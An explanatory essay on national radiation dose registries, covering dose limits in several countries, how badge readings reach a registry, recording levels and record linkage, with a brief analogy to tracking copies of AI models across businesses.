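# National dose registries: tracking radiation workers across employers, and what they suggest for AI systems

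## Why radiation doses must be added up across employers

A national dose registry is a central record of the radiation dose each monitored worker in a country has received from all employers. People work with radiation in nuclear power stations, hospitals, dental surgeries, universities and factories. Most of them wear a small badge, and a laboratory reads it and reports the result to the employer. But the legal dose limit applies to a person's total dose across all jobs. If someone works for four employers in a year, each employer's records cover only part of that dose. Registries exist so that the four figures can be added together, because without the total nobody can tell whether the person has stayed within the limit.

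Artificial intelligence poses a similar problem. One AI model can run as thousands of copies for many businesses at once, and each business has records only of what its own copies did. How far the comparison holds depends on how dose registries work in practice, including what they add up.

### What the figures measure

Two workers can absorb the same energy from radiation and run quite different risks, because alpha particles do more damage than gamma rays and some organs develop cancer more readily than others. Effective dose is a single figure that allows for both. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency for civilian nuclear sites and radioactive material, adopted it in 1991. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a large revision of its rules, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, and explained the concept again there: a series of correction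 factors translates the risk of any exposure into a dose to the entire body. Written out, the calculation is

E = Σ_T w_T × (Σ_R w_R × D_T,R)

where D_T,R is the energy per kilogram that radiation of type R leaves in organ T, w_R is a weight for the type of radiation (1 for gamma rays and X-rays, 20 for alpha particles) and w_T is a weight for the organ. The organ weights add up to 1. The lungs have a weight of 0.12, so 10 units of gamma dose to the lungs alone count as 1.2 units of effective dose, while the same 10 units spread evenly over the whole body count as 10.

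Radiation doses are measured in millisieverts (mSv). US rules use the rem, which equals 10 mSv, and the millirem, a thousandth of a rem. For scale, the US limit for a member of the public is 100 millirem, or 1 mSv, a year.

Radiation workers wear a dosimeter, a badge or small electronic device that measures their dose. *Dosimetric data on radiation workers in Switzerland* (Moser, 1991) described a typical arrangement in which ten approved laboratories, known as dosimetry services, sent out badges every month. Most were thermoluminescent badges, which contain a crystal that stores some of the energy it absorbs from radiation and releases it as light when heated. The brighter the light, the higher the dose. A badge only registers radiation from outside the body. Where workers may also take in enough radioactive material to need monitoring, US rules require the employer to estimate that dose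 separately and add it to the external dose.

Methods of calculating radiation doses have changed several times since the 1970s, so one person's record may mix doses that laboratories calculated differently. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body of specialists, advises adding them without correcting the old ones. The NRC relies on that advice in its proposal, which would let employers choose among several newer methods.

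### Why small doses count together

Adding up a worker's doses makes sense only if the harm depends on the total. Under the linear no-threshold model (LNT) that regulators use, the chance of a fatal cancer rises in proportion to dose, all the way down to zero, so four doses of 12 mSv carry the same risk as a single dose of 48 mSv. Radiation burns and similar tissue damage occur only above a threshold dose, and the body repairs itself between exposures, so for these injuries four modest doses spread over a year are much less dangerous than one large one.

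The NRC cites a fatal cancer risk of 5 in 10,000 per rem (10 mSv). At that rate, a dose of 12 mSv adds about 0.06 percentage points to a person's lifetime risk of dying from cancer, and 48 mSv adds about 0.24. The average American's baseline risk is around 20 percent.

Nobody has directly observed an effect of 0.24 points. The estimate extends a line fitted to data on people who received higher doses, chiefly survivors of the atomic bombings. The ICRP concedes that at a few tens of millisieverts, population studies generally cannot show whether the risk has risen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider its reliance on this linear model. The agency decided to keep it, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), though its proposal discusses the uncertainty at low doses at length. For now, the assumption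 that makes doses additive remains in American regulation and in the ICRP's recommendations.

### Limits by the year, by five years and by career

An employer cannot manage a lifetime's risk directly. Regulators care about the dose a worker accumulates over decades, and a yearly cap is a practical way to keep it down. The NRC describes its annual limits as "essentially fractionated lifetime totals." Countries have divided the lifetime total in different ways.

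The ICRP used to recommend a limit of 50 mSv a year for workers. Around 1990 it changed this to 20 mSv a year averaged over five years, with no single year above 50. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses the same limits in its Basic Safety Standards. The European Union's Directive 2013/59/Euratom is ordinarily stricter, with a limit of 20 mSv in any single year. National authorities may authorise up to 50 in special circumstances, if the average over any five consecutive years does not exceed 20. Germany's Radiation Protection Act also limits the sum of a worker's annual doses over a career to 400 mSv, which is twenty years at the full annual limit. Beyond that, the authority can allow at most another 10 mSv a year, with the worker's written consent.

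The United States has never adopted the ICRP's lower limit. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Occupational Dose Limits* requires a licensee (an organisation with a licence to use radioactive material or run a nuclear site) to keep each adult worker's dose at or below 5 rem (50 mSv) a year, with no averaging over longer periods. The NRC considered the ICRP's figure for its 1991 rule but rejected it, citing its own regulatory experience. The commissioners later turned down a staff recommendation to start work on a lower limit, and in 2021 the agency rejected petitions to double the existing one to 10 rem. The revision proposed in July 2026 would keep the limit at 5 rem, as the NRC (2026) stressed when announcing it.

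The US text also requires a licensee to reduce the dose it allows a worker in the current year by whatever that worker has received "while employed by any other person". Each employer must therefore add up the worker's doses, and can do so only with figures from the worker's other employers.

### A worked example: four outages in one year

Reactors shut down every year or two for refuelling and repair. Plants staff these outages largely with contractors, some of whom move on to the next plant when the work ends. Suppose a contractor works at four outages in one year, each under a different licensee, and receives 12 mSv at each, for a total of 48 mSv. Each licensee records only 12 mSv, which is well below every limit, but whether the total is also within the limit depends on which rule applies.

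| Rule | Limit on effective dose | A year of 48 mSv |
|---|---|---|
| ICRP and IAEA | 20 mSv a year averaged over five years; at most 50 in one year | Acceptable if the other four years add up to 52 mSv or less |
| European Union | 20 mSv in a year; up to 50 with special authorisation | A breach, unless the authority had authorised it |
| Germany | The EU limits, plus 400 mSv over a career | As for the EU; also uses up 12 percent of the career allowance |
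| United States | 50 mSv a year | Within the limit by 2 mSv |

In the EU, the contractor exceeds the ordinary limit at the second outage, with a total of 24 mSv. The second plant can foresee this if it knows the dose from the first. In the United States, the contractor has already received 36 mSv before the fourth outage, so the fourth plant may give at most 14 mSv before reaching the 50 mSv limit. If it doesn't know about the earlier doses, it will assume that the full 50 mSv is available. After another 12 mSv at the fourth outage, the worker has 2 mSv left for the rest of the year, and a fifth employer who doesn't know that could exceed the legal limit in an afternoon.

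A five-year average also needs a rule about which five years to count. Suppose a regulator uses fixed five-year blocks, and a worker receives 48 mSv in the last year of one block, 48 mSv in the first year of the next, and 13 mSv in every other year. Each block adds up to exactly 100 mSv, the most that an average limit of 20 mSv a year allows. But any five consecutive years that include both 48 mSv years add up to 135 mSv. The EU's rule prevents this by applying the average to "any five consecutive years", which requires someone to recalculate the total every year with figures from up to five years back.

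The American rules may soon require the same sort of sum. The NRC proposes a "planned occupational dose limit extension", which would let a licensee draw on allowance that a worker left unused in earlier years. The available dose would be five times the annual limit, 250 mSv, minus what the worker received in the current year and the four before it. The total for the current year could not exceed twice the limit, 100 mSv. If the contractor in the example had received 10 mSv in each of the previous four years, the unused allowance would be 162 mSv, but the yearly cap would let a licensee authorise only another 52 mSv that year. Today it could allow 2 mSv. The licensee would have to approve the extension in writing beforehand, tell the worker the expected dose and the risk, and establish the worker's dose over all five years. If it missed an earlier job, it would overestimate the unused allowance.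 Texas Public Radio reported in August 2026 that the rule could take effect early in 2027.

There is some evidence that having to add up past doses deters employers. Since 1991, US rules have offered another way to exceed the annual limit in exceptional situations, called a planned special exposure. The licensee must first determine the worker's lifetime dose, and the extra doses may not total more than five times the annual limit over that lifetime. No licensee has ever reported using this option. The NRC blames the administrative burden, including having to reconstruct lifetime dose histories. That is plausible, but the agency also says that workers rarely approach even small fractions of the limits, so many plants may never have wanted the option.

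High doses are rare partly because, for about fifty years, US licensees have had to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are already below the limit. The same proposal would delete this requirement, which the NRC now calls subjective and expensive. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, told reporters that without it companies would lose an incentive to maintain the practices that protected workers. If he is right and doses rise towards the limit, adding them up across employers will matter for more workers than it does today.

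### Who works at several sites

The legal terms for radiation workers who move between sites are "outside workers" or "transient individuals"; "itinerant workers" covers them all. They move for different reasons, and how hard it is to add up their doses depends on the reason.

Outage contractors are the clearest case, because much of the dose in nuclear power comes in short bursts of repair work in places that are normally closed. Swiss figures for 1989 published by Moser show that workers in nuclear power stations, permanent staff and contractors together, made up about 7 percent of the country's radiation workers but received about 75 percent of the total dose. Of 55,490 radiation workers, 80 received more than 20 mSv, the figure the ICRP settled on soon afterwards, and 75 of those 80 worked in nuclear power stations. One missing record is most likely to hide a breach for these workers.

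Industrial radiographers check welds and castings for cracks with a strong radioactive source, often iridium-192. Pipelines and storage tanks cannot be brought to them, so they take the source to refineries, shipyards and building sites. The NRC has separate licence categories for radiography at a fixed location and at "temporary job sites". A radiographer may visit dozens of sites in a year on one employer's badge, which makes the yearly dose easy to add up. It is harder to add up when the radiographer changes firms mid-year or takes shifts with a second one.

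It is less obvious that hospital staff move between employers, but a cardiologist who guides catheters under live X-ray imaging may work three days a week at a public hospital and two at a private clinic, with a badge from each. Swiss hospitals monitored 12,303 people in 1989. Their average dose was 0.08 mSv, and only four received more than 10 mSv. For nearly all of them, adding a dose from a second employer would make no practical difference. The exceptions are the few who stand beside the patient through long procedures, whose higher doses don't show up in the average.

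### How registries began

In December 1968 the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, ordered certain licensees to report their workers' doses to a central repository. A later NRC issue paper, *Reporting of Occupational Exposure*, lists the commission's reasons, the first of which was to identify people monitored by more than one licensee. The order covered the four groups with the greatest potential for significant doses: power reactors, industrial radiographers, fuel processors and fabricators, and manufacturers and distributors of certain radioactive materials. The commission entered the reports into the Radiation Exposure Information and Reporting System (REIRS), which the NRC still runs. There is a published summary for every year since 1969.

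The number of temporary workers at US plants then rose from about 2,000 in 1972 to about 23,000 in 1976, according to a Clark University study quoted in *Nuclear Janitors Risk Health and Safety* (Christy, 1984). Their share of the industry's total dose rose from 24 to 47 percent over the same period. Christy described the "jumpers" or "glow-boys", whom contractors hired to crawl into steam generators and make repairs. In an extremely difficult repair, a jumper might reach the maximum exposure within minutes, and the next one would go in. Robert Gillette had written about "transient" nuclear workers in *Science* by 1974. Critics complained that utilities met the individual dose limit by exposing more people. Licensees still use additional workers to spread out the dose, according to the NRC's 2026 proposal.

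Some jumpers worked at as many as five plants in one calendar year, according to NRC records that Christy cites. Companies already sent the agency quarterly reports of jumpers' names and doses. But the next plant relied on jumpers to report what they had received, and someone who lived on such jobs had a reason to leave something out. Christy was a freelance journalist who wrote for a magazine critical of big business, and her article gives little space to the industry's side, but her account of the proposed remedy came from the industry. In 1982 the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, calculated that a shared computer system to track jumpers' employment records would cost about $150,000 and that five utilities would be enough to run it. A survey of all US utilities then found too few willing to take part. Thirteen companies, about a third of the total, would not commit any money.

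In 1975 the NRC proposed that every holder of one of its specific licences should report doses. Most of the objections came from medical licensees, who argued that the data had no practical value, that the paperwork would make health care more expensive, and that doses from NRC-licensed material could not be separated from other doses, such as those from X-ray machines. The agency asked licensees how much time and money a trial year had taken, and the median answer was 2.75 minutes and 65 cents per monitored person. It imposed the wider requirement for 1978 and 1979 only. After amendments in the 1980s, the requirement again applied to a short list of licence types that does not include general medical licences.

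Japan's registry began in 1978, according to *Life-style and Other Characteristics of Radiation Workers at Nuclear Facilities in Japan* (Murata, Miyake and colleagues, 2007), when the Radiation Effects Association set up a centre to register the doses of almost all radiation workers at nuclear power plants and associated facilities. The plants handed over records from as far back as 1957, so the centre could calculate career totals from the start. It was soon recording the doses of tens of thousands of workers a year. Canada's registry, which the federal health department keeps, has records from 1951 and covers hospitals and dental practices as well as nuclear plants.

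No international rule required any of these countries to have a registry. The IAEA's safety standards require someone to keep workers' dose records, but that can be the regulator, a state registry or the employer. The IAEA's *National Dose Registry*, a guidance page, recommends that countries consider a central registry, partly because an employer's records can be lost when the employer closes.

Before Switzerland had a national registry, its workers' dose records were scattered. From 1963, regulations provided for every worker to have a radiation booklet recording their employment and dose history, similar to the passbooks that travelling workers carry today. Moser considered the booklets the most complete source on any individual, but about 15,000 different employers kept them. The dosimetry services had their own records, but they had always sent results to the employer and often lacked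 the wearer's full personal details. The three national supervisory authorities agreed to build a registry, which began a test phase in 1990 with data on about 100,000 people. Much of the data on earlier exposure was unreliable. Figures from application forms were often wrong, and it was sometimes impossible to tell a dose of zero from a missing value.

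## How a badge reading becomes a national record

Switzerland's first registry inherited errors that employers, laboratories and workers had made years earlier. Registries now get most of their figures through a more regular process. A laboratory issues a badge, reads it after a worker has worn it, and calculates the dose. Someone then sends the dose to the registry, where software checks it before storing it. Countries differ on who sends the dose and how soon, who may change it once the registry has it, and how small a dose is worth recording.

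### Issuing and wearing the badge

Health Canada's *The Journey of a Dosimeter* (2023) describes what happens to badges from the federal department's dosimetry service, which runs alongside the national registry. The service has nearly 13,000 client organisations with more than 100,000 workers, and it ships over 600,000 badges a year. A barcode on each badge links it to one worker's entry in the service's database. Every later step depends on that link, because the laboratory never sees who actually wore the badge.

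A Canadian worker usually wears a badge for three months, or less in a high-risk job. European practice varies more. HERCA, the association of Europe's radiation protection authorities, surveyed its members in 2021 and received answers from 24 of 32 countries. According to its *Report on the outcome of the questionnaire* (2024), 11 countries use a one-month period and four use periods of two to four months. Another eight set the period by the worker's category. It is one month for category A, which under EU law means people who could receive more than 6 mSv a year, and three months for category B, the other exposed workers.

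When workers wear a badge for three months, the laboratory may not measure the dose from an accident in the first week until the fourth month, unless someone notices the accident and sends the badge in early. Workers in high-dose areas therefore often also carry an electronic dosimeter, which shows the dose as it builds up. In 12 of the 24 countries, itinerant workers wear both.

The position of the badge also affects the result. French medical staff wear theirs at chest level under the lead apron (Lopes, Baudin and colleagues, *Cohort profile*, 2023), and the reading counts as the dose to the whole body. But the apron leaves the head and arms uncovered, so the badge misses part of the dose a cardiologist receives at the X-ray table. One remedy is to wear a second badge outside the apron and combine the two readings with a formula. Some authorities told HERCA that they wanted common rules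 on when to require this and which formula to use. Without such rules, cardiologists in different countries can have different recorded doses for the same exposure.

### From a reading to a dose of record

At the end of the period, the badges go back to the laboratory, where Health Canada's machines take them apart and feed them into automated readers. These readers use light instead of heat to release the energy stored in the crystal. Staff then reset the badges for their next wearers, so anyone who later disputes the dose has to rely on the laboratory's records.

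Laboratories calibrate badges so that the reading gives the dose in soft tissue 10 mm below the spot where the badge sits, a quantity written Hp(10). ISO's *Radiation protection* (2023), the final draft of an international standard on dose records, formally defines it. Registries use Hp(10) to estimate the effective dose from sources outside the body, because measuring effective dose directly would require a detector in each organ. The estimate is good when radiation reaches the whole body fairly evenly, and poorer for someone wearing a lead apron.

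Badges also pick up natural radiation. Health Canada's technologists subtract the natural part of each reading and report the rest as the occupational dose. In 17 of the 24 countries that replied to HERCA, no law recommends this correction, though some of them make it anyway under technical guidelines. The correction hardly matters for a contractor who received 12 mSv at one outage. But natural radiation can be most of a dental assistant's reading, so the correction can determine whether she appears in the statistics as exposed.

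Badges don't measure every dose. If a worker may have inhaled or swallowed radioactive material, specialists estimate the dose by measuring the radiation coming from the body or analysing samples such as urine. In France the occupational doctor can enter data directly in the national registry, according to *Article 23 de l'arrêté du 23 juin 2023*, a summary by OPPBTP, a safety body for the construction industry. Airline crews receive cosmic radiation at altitude, and software calculates each person's dose from their flights. Twelve of the countries in HERCA's survey use the same program, CARI.

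The outcome of these steps is the worker's dose of record, the official figure for the period.

### Who has to report it

| Country | Who sends the dose | Whose doses the registry receives |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | The licensed dosimetry service | Nuclear energy workers, and X-ray workers under parallel rules |
| United States | The licensee, once a year | Workers at a short list of licence types |
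| South Korea | A separate report for each institution where the worker has a badge | Workers in nuclear-related jobs, including nuclear medicine and radiotherapy |
| France | The dosimetry laboratory; nuclear sites also send electronic readings | Workers in category A or B, and some others |
| Australia | The employer | Workers whose employer has joined |

Canadian law puts the duty on the laboratory. Under section 19 of the Government of Canada's *Radiation Protection Regulations*, every licensed dosimetry service must file the following for each nuclear energy worker whose dose it has measured:

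- given names, surname and any previous surname
- Social Insurance Number
- gender
- job category
- date, province and country of birth
- exposure to radon progeny, the radioactive decay products of radon gas, which are a hazard in uranium mines
- effective dose, and equivalent dose, which is the dose to a single part of the body such as the skin or the lens of the eye

A dosimetry service's licence specifies how often it must file doses with the registry. Because the services file for employers, the registry receives doses from far fewer senders. Health Canada's service alone files for nearly 13,000 organisations, which don't have to remember to send the doses themselves. Health Canada counts about one million people in the registry since 1951, more than 170,000 of them in the present workforce.

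The United States requires employers to report doses. Licensees in certain categories, such as power reactors and industrial radiography firms, must send the NRC a Form 5 record for each monitored worker by 30 April, covering the previous calendar year. A dose received in early January can therefore take almost sixteen months to reach REIRS, and the worker may have worked several more outages by then.

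In South Korea, someone who works at two or more institutions wears a separate badge at each, and the registry receives the doses as separate reports. *A Cohort Study of Korean Radiation Workers* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2020) describes how the registry then adds up the doses under the worker's personal identification number. The total is correct even if no hospital knows about the worker's other jobs. The registry's data go back to 1984. Like the American registry, it leaves out many medical staff, and those it includes work mostly in nuclear medicine and radiotherapy.

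France has required laboratories to send results to a central body since 1968, at first on paper. In 2005 it opened an online registry, SISERI, described in *Information system for monitoring occupational exposure to ionizing radiation (SISERI) in France* (Lestaevel, Bah and colleagues, 2026). Laboratories send the badge results, and employers supply details of the worker and the job. Some employers must also send readings from electronic dosimeters at least once a week, according to OPPBTP's *Article 17 de l'arrêté du 23 juin 2023* (2023). A translation of the Labour Code by French Business Law, a legal website, limits this requirement to establishments with a "basic nuclear installation", the French legal term for reactors and other major nuclear facilities. The idea goes back to a 1990 European directive, which envisaged nuclear sites exchanging itinerant workers' doses "in real time".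 Figures from the electricity company EDF showed about 1.8 dose values a day for each exposed worker in its plants, so the planners designed SISERI to take tens of millions of values a year.

According to a guide for employers from IRSN (2023), the institute that then ran SISERI, French law requires individual monitoring only for workers in category A or B, those who may receive more than 6 mSv a year from radon, and those who respond to radiological emergencies, so not everyone who wears a badge must have a record. More than a third of the medical, dental and veterinary workforce is in neither category A nor B. Many of these people still appeared in SISERI until 2023, when some practices and clinics began to apply the rule strictly and stopped registering them. This was the main reason the number of monitored workers fell to 360,743 that year. One European authority told HERCA of a related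 trend, in which medical and veterinary employers reclassify category A work as category B or use a single dosimeter for a group. Changes like these can make a workforce look smaller or less exposed when the work itself has not changed.

Australia has a national registry that employers can choose to join. *The Australian National Radiation Dose Register*, a page by the federal radiation protection agency, ARPANSA, explains how to sign an organisation up, and a companion page gives reasons to "consider joining". The employer registers, signs a service agreement and uploads a file, free of charge. The registry is open to every industry that monitors its workers, and the agency's stated goal is to include all occupationally exposed workers in the country. By late 2025 it held records for over 64,000 people. That figure counts everyone on file, so it is better compared with Canada's one million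 than with France's 360,743, which covers a single year.

### Checks on arrival

Most of the checks at the registry concern format and completeness. American licensees can check their file with a free program, REIRView, before sending it. After submitting it, they receive an emailed report of errors, warnings and dose totals, which they must review and answer. Licensees may still send scanned or paper forms, and staff then type in the figures and compare them with the originals. The NRC discourages this because retyping can introduce errors. Several licensees have sent Form 4, the worker's cumulative history, which lacks some of the required information and cannot replace Form 5.

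By 2020, IRSN and the French labour ministry had found that employers often left out the worker's occupation and sector, even though reporting was compulsory. These omissions did not stop employers from issuing badges or laboratories from sending results. Laboratories and employers were also not checking data well enough before sending it. IRSN's *Le nouveau système d'information de la surveillance de l'exposition aux rayonnements ionisants* (2023) announced in June of that year that the ministry and IRSN had opened a rebuilt registry after three years' work. The new software automatically checks the identification numbers of the worker and the workplace, rejects incomplete records and alerts the sender at once.

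A refused record leaves the dose missing from the worker's total until the sender corrects it. Lestaevel and colleagues consider the new system satisfactory so far, though they work for the authority that now runs it. They concede that its quality depends on workplaces sending good data on time.

In Australia the software returns an error report if a file breaks the rules, but ARPANSA neither alters the doses nor checks the calculations behind them. The other registries' format checks would not catch a plausible wrong dose either, such as one from a badge left in a drawer for three months.

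### What the registry keeps

According to the IAEA, a typical registry holds personal, employment and dosimetric data on every occupationally exposed worker in the country. ISO's *Radiological protection*, published in December 2023 as ISO 24426, lists the same contents and their uses. A registry helps authorities control and safeguard dose records, notifies them and the licensee when a worker exceeds a limit, supports health research, and supplies dose histories for planning work and for compensation claims.

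Employment data are usually the weakest part of the record. Three countries told HERCA that they needed better data, especially on what workers do. The Korean registry groups people by type of institution, so its military category may mix researchers, teachers and technicians. In France, the "Others" category, which includes workers with no recorded activity, made up 13 percent of monitored workers in 2015 and 5 percent in 2023. A registry can still add up one person's doses, but these gaps make it harder to find out which jobs produce high doses. ISO 24426 is meant to help by providing a common list of sectors and occupations, though Lestaevel and colleagues warn that switching to the common format could make some older international data unusable.

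Dosimetric data can be a single dose or several kinds of dose. SISERI stores whole-body doses from photons and neutrons; doses to the skin, hands and lens of the eye; radon doses; calculated doses for aircrew; and readings from electronic dosimeters.

A registry can produce different totals for the same worker from the same data. Health Canada offers two versions of a worker's dose history. The general version assigns each dose to the year in which the wearing period began, and its five-year total covers the previous five calendar years. The version for the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the nuclear regulator, uses fixed five-year blocks, the first of which began in 2001. A new block began in January 2026, so a high dose from 2025 no longer counts towards the five-year total in the CNSC version but still counts in the general one.

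### Changing a dose after filing

A dose of record can be wrong for innocent reasons, such as a badge left on a coat in the X-ray room. But an employer also has a motive to remove a high dose, and a worker close to the limit may want it removed too, because they could lose work. Canada's procedure for X-ray workers takes account of both possibilities and is set out in the Federal Provincial Territorial Radiation Protection Committee's *Guidelines for Making Changes to Dose-Related Information in the National Dose Registry* (2006).

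Before dose information in the registry can be changed, the employer must investigate and write a report giving the reasons for the change, the circumstances and any calculations. The employer signs the request, and the worker signs a statement that they accept the change and understand its implications. The regulator can then approve, amend or refuse the request. If it approves, it writes to the dosimetry service, which sends the official correction to the registry. The employer and the worker can appeal against a refusal. Nuclear licensees also need approval, under the CNSC's *Making Changes to Dose-Related Information Filed with the National Dose Registry* (2004). The commission published newer guidance on such changes in 2021.

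Dosimetry services can correct their own processing errors without approval, as long as they tell the employer and keep a record of every change indefinitely for inspectors. Approval is also not required to subtract natural radiation that the service forgot to subtract, or to change the wearing period. The committee wanted to avoid burdening regulators with minor requests. But changing the wearing period can move a dose from one year into another, which may matter to someone near an annual limit.

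In France, occupational physicians are responsible for confirming high doses. Between 2015 and 2023, SISERI showed one to ten workers a year above the 20 mSv limit, and fewer than half of these cases were eventually confirmed. One unconfirmed dose can distort the statistics for a whole sector. In 2023, the average dose among exposed workers in non-nuclear industry was 1.42 mSv, but it would have been 1.21 mSv without a single case that was still awaiting confirmation. Around 16 percent of the sector's roughly 14,000 monitored workers, or some 2,300 people, had a measurable dose. For one person to raise their average by 0.21 mSv, the recorded dose must have been near 500 mSv, which would mean either a serious accident or a badge left beside a source.

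### The recording level, and what disappears below it

The regulator sets a recording level, which ISO 24426 defines as the dose at or above which a value must go into the worker's record. Lower doses usually count as zero because very low readings are unreliable. After natural radiation is subtracted, a reading of 0.03 mSv may be only measurement error. RRPPS's *Approved dosimetry service* gives the recording level of a British hospital dosimetry service as 0.1 mSv "for any single measurement". French laboratories use 0.05 or 0.1 mSv. In the Korean study, doses of 0.1 mSv or less counted as zero.

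For one reading the loss is tiny, but if the level applies to each reading separately, the losses grow with the number of readings. Suppose a Korean technologist works at three hospitals, wears a badge at each, and receives 0.1 mSv at each hospital every quarter. If the laboratory reads the badges quarterly, the true dose for the year is

3 badges × 4 readings × 0.1 mSv = 1.2 mSv

and the registry's total is zero. If the technologist did the same work for one hospital, a single badge would show 0.3 mSv every quarter and the registry would have the full 1.2 mSv. South Korea's method of joining reports across employers cannot recover this dose, because each reading became zero before the registry added them up.

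| Badges | Readings a year | Most that can vanish at a level of 0.05 mSv | Most that can vanish at a level of 0.1 mSv |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.2 mSv | 0.4 mSv |
| 1 | 12 | 0.6 mSv | 1.2 mSv |
| 3 | 4 | 0.6 mSv | 1.2 mSv |
| 3 | 12 | 1.8 mSv | 3.6 mSv |

These are upper bounds. If the technologist's true doses were spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 mSv, about half as much would be lost. Because 1.2 mSv is 6 percent of a 20 mSv limit, losing it would hide a breach only for someone already close to the limit. But it is more than the 1 mSv a year that makes someone a "worker" under the Canadian guidelines for X-ray staff. Over a forty-year career the loss could reach 48 mSv, as much as the contractor in the earlier example received from four outages.

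Registries could reduce the loss by storing the low readings as the laboratory measured them, because random errors partly cancel when readings are added. If each reading had a random error of 0.03 mSv, twelve readings of 0.09 mSv would give a usable total of 1.08 mSv, with an error of about 0.1 mSv. Errors that go the same way every time, such as subtracting too much natural radiation, would add up along with the doses.

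The recording level also changes averages. In 2023 the average dose in French medical, dental and veterinary work was 0.29 mSv, but that covers only the 13 percent of monitored staff who had a dose above the level. Across all monitored staff, the average was less than 0.04 mSv.

Doses recorded as zero in a registry can include small exposures, which affects research that uses the data. Of the 20,608 workers in the Korean cohort, 7,901 had a recorded cumulative dose of zero, and Park and colleagues used such workers as the unexposed group when comparing cancer rates. If their badges were read quarterly, a worker in that group who wore one badge could have received up to about 3 mSv over the average follow-up of eight years. The average cumulative dose in the whole cohort was 11.8 mSv, so the exposed and unexposed groups may differ somewhat less in dose than the records suggest.

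## How a registry knows that two records belong to one person

A registry can add up a worker's doses only after a person or software has decided which records belong to that worker, a step researchers call record linkage. Even if laboratories measure every badge perfectly, the total will be wrong if a dose is filed under the wrong person.

### Two ways to get a total wrong

Maria Keller, an invented pipe fitter, receives 9 mSv at one German plant, marries, and receives 8 mSv at another plant as Maria Vogt. Her true total for the year is 17 mSv, which leaves 3 mSv under the EU's ordinary limit of 20. A hospital radiographer, also called Maria Keller, has received 6 mSv and has 14 left.

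| Linkage | Total in the registry | Room the registry shows | True room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 17 mSv for the fitter, 6 mSv for the radiographer | 3 and 14 mSv | 3 and 14 mSv |
| Fitter split over two names | 9 mSv as Keller, 8 mSv as Vogt | 11 or 12 mSv | 3 mSv |
| Fitter and radiographer merged | 23 mSv | None | 3 and 14 mSv |

Suppose a third plant wants the fitter for a job that will give her 8 mSv. If it sees only the record under Vogt, it will expect her to end the year at 16 mSv, but she will reach 25 mSv. At the NRC's figure for cancer risk, the 5 mSv above the limit add about 0.025 percentage points to her lifetime risk of a fatal cancer. That increase is small, but split records can hide a similar breach every year, and they also make her recorded career total too low.

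Merging the two women's records exposes nobody to more radiation, but they both lose work. The plant turns away a fitter who had 3 mSv left, and the hospital takes a radiographer off X-ray procedures although she had used less than a third of her limit.

A merger is easier to discover than a split record, at least when the combined total exceeds a limit. In Germany, the Federal Office for Radiation Protection (BfS) runs the national registry and reports each apparent breach to the supervisory authority, which investigates whether it is real (BfS, *Die berufliche Strahlenexposition in Deutschland 2023*, 2025). A worker who wrongly loses a job because of a merger also has strong reason to complain. A split record triggers no alert, and a worker close to the limit may prefer that nobody notices it.

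If the software links records only when names and birth dates match exactly, a typing error or a new surname splits one worker's record in two. If a contractor registers with ten employers over a career, and each registration has a 1 percent chance of containing such a discrepancy, the chance of at least one split is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10 percent. Looser rules would prevent some of these splits, but they would also merge more records that belong to different people.

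Strict matching rules can also merge the records of different people. Germany monitored about 422,000 people in 2023. If one in 2,000 of them is named Thomas Müller, that makes 211 men and 22,155 possible pairs. If their birth dates fall evenly over 40 years, or about 14,600 days, one or two of those pairs will share a birth date. Other common names add more such pairs. Place of birth would separate most of them, if employers had recorded it correctly.

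### Numbers that the state has already issued

Frasch, who had retired as head of the German registry, reported in *Auswirkungen des neuen Strahlenschutzgesetzes auf das Strahlenschutzregister und die berufliche Strahlenüberwachung* that most European countries avoid this guesswork by using a national identity number or a social security number. Canada uses its Social Insurance Number. Its dosimetry services also file personal details, including any previous surname, which help to catch mistakes. If someone enters another person's number, the name and birth date will not match it. A previous surname on file would have kept Maria Keller's records together.

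The NRC gives licensees more choice. They must identify each worker by a unique number, but the Social Security number is only one option, and REIRS also holds passport numbers. In *Privacy Impact Assessment Radiation Exposure Information and Reporting System (REIRS)*, the NRC's own review of how it handles personal data, Brock (2023) acknowledged that when licensees use numbers inconsistently, it is "difficult to impossible to track lifetime exposure." A contractor might give a Social Security number at one plant and a passport number at the next. If a record arrives with no number, REIRS assigns a new one, so the record is not linked to the person's earlier and later records. Anyone who asks for that worker's history may then receive an incomplete one.

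The checks on arrival don't catch a dose filed under a new identity or another worker's. The NRC's contractor checks the format, the number of records and the collective dose, which is the sum of all the doses in the file. Misfiling a dose changes neither the number of records nor the collective dose.

South Korea uses a personal identification number to link a worker's reports within a registry, but the country has more than one registry. One covers nuclear-related jobs. Another covers staff who work with diagnostic X-rays, and the Korea Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has managed it since 1996. Both hold the same kind of number. A technologist who splits the week between nuclear medicine and diagnostic radiology may therefore have doses in both registries, and someone has to combine them to get the true total.

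Ko, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Occupational Radiation Exposure and Validity of National Dosimetry Registry*, matched people without relying on the number. They had measured the doses of 56 interventional radiologists, who treat patients under live X-ray imaging, and wanted to compare them with the registry's figures for the same quarter. They linked the records by name, sex and date of birth, and confirmed each link by the person's job and the name and address of the hospital. This method should be reliable for 56 volunteers from a specialist society with about 260 active members. It would work badly for itinerant workers, because their employer's address changes when they move, so the confirmation step would reject many correct links.

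| Country | Main identifier | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Social Insurance Number | Someone enters a wrong number and nobody compares it with the other details |
| United States | Social Security number or another unique number | Plants use different numbers for one worker, or none |
| South Korea | Personal identification number | A worker's doses are in two registries |
| Germany | Register number derived from the social security number | Doses from before the end of 2018 have no such number |

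All four countries can use numbers that the state issued to people for other purposes, but no state issues such numbers to copies of an AI model.

### Germany's one-way number

German law once barred the registry from using the social security number. It could store only names, birth dates and a few other personal details, which Frasch described as often incomplete or wrong. He considered a unique identifier especially important in Germany because so many people are monitored there and the 400 mSv career limit requires records to be linked correctly over a whole working life. The EU's 2013 directive on radiation protection then made such an identifier compulsory. Since 31 December 2018, everyone in the registry has needed a *Strahlenschutzregisternummer*, or SSR number.

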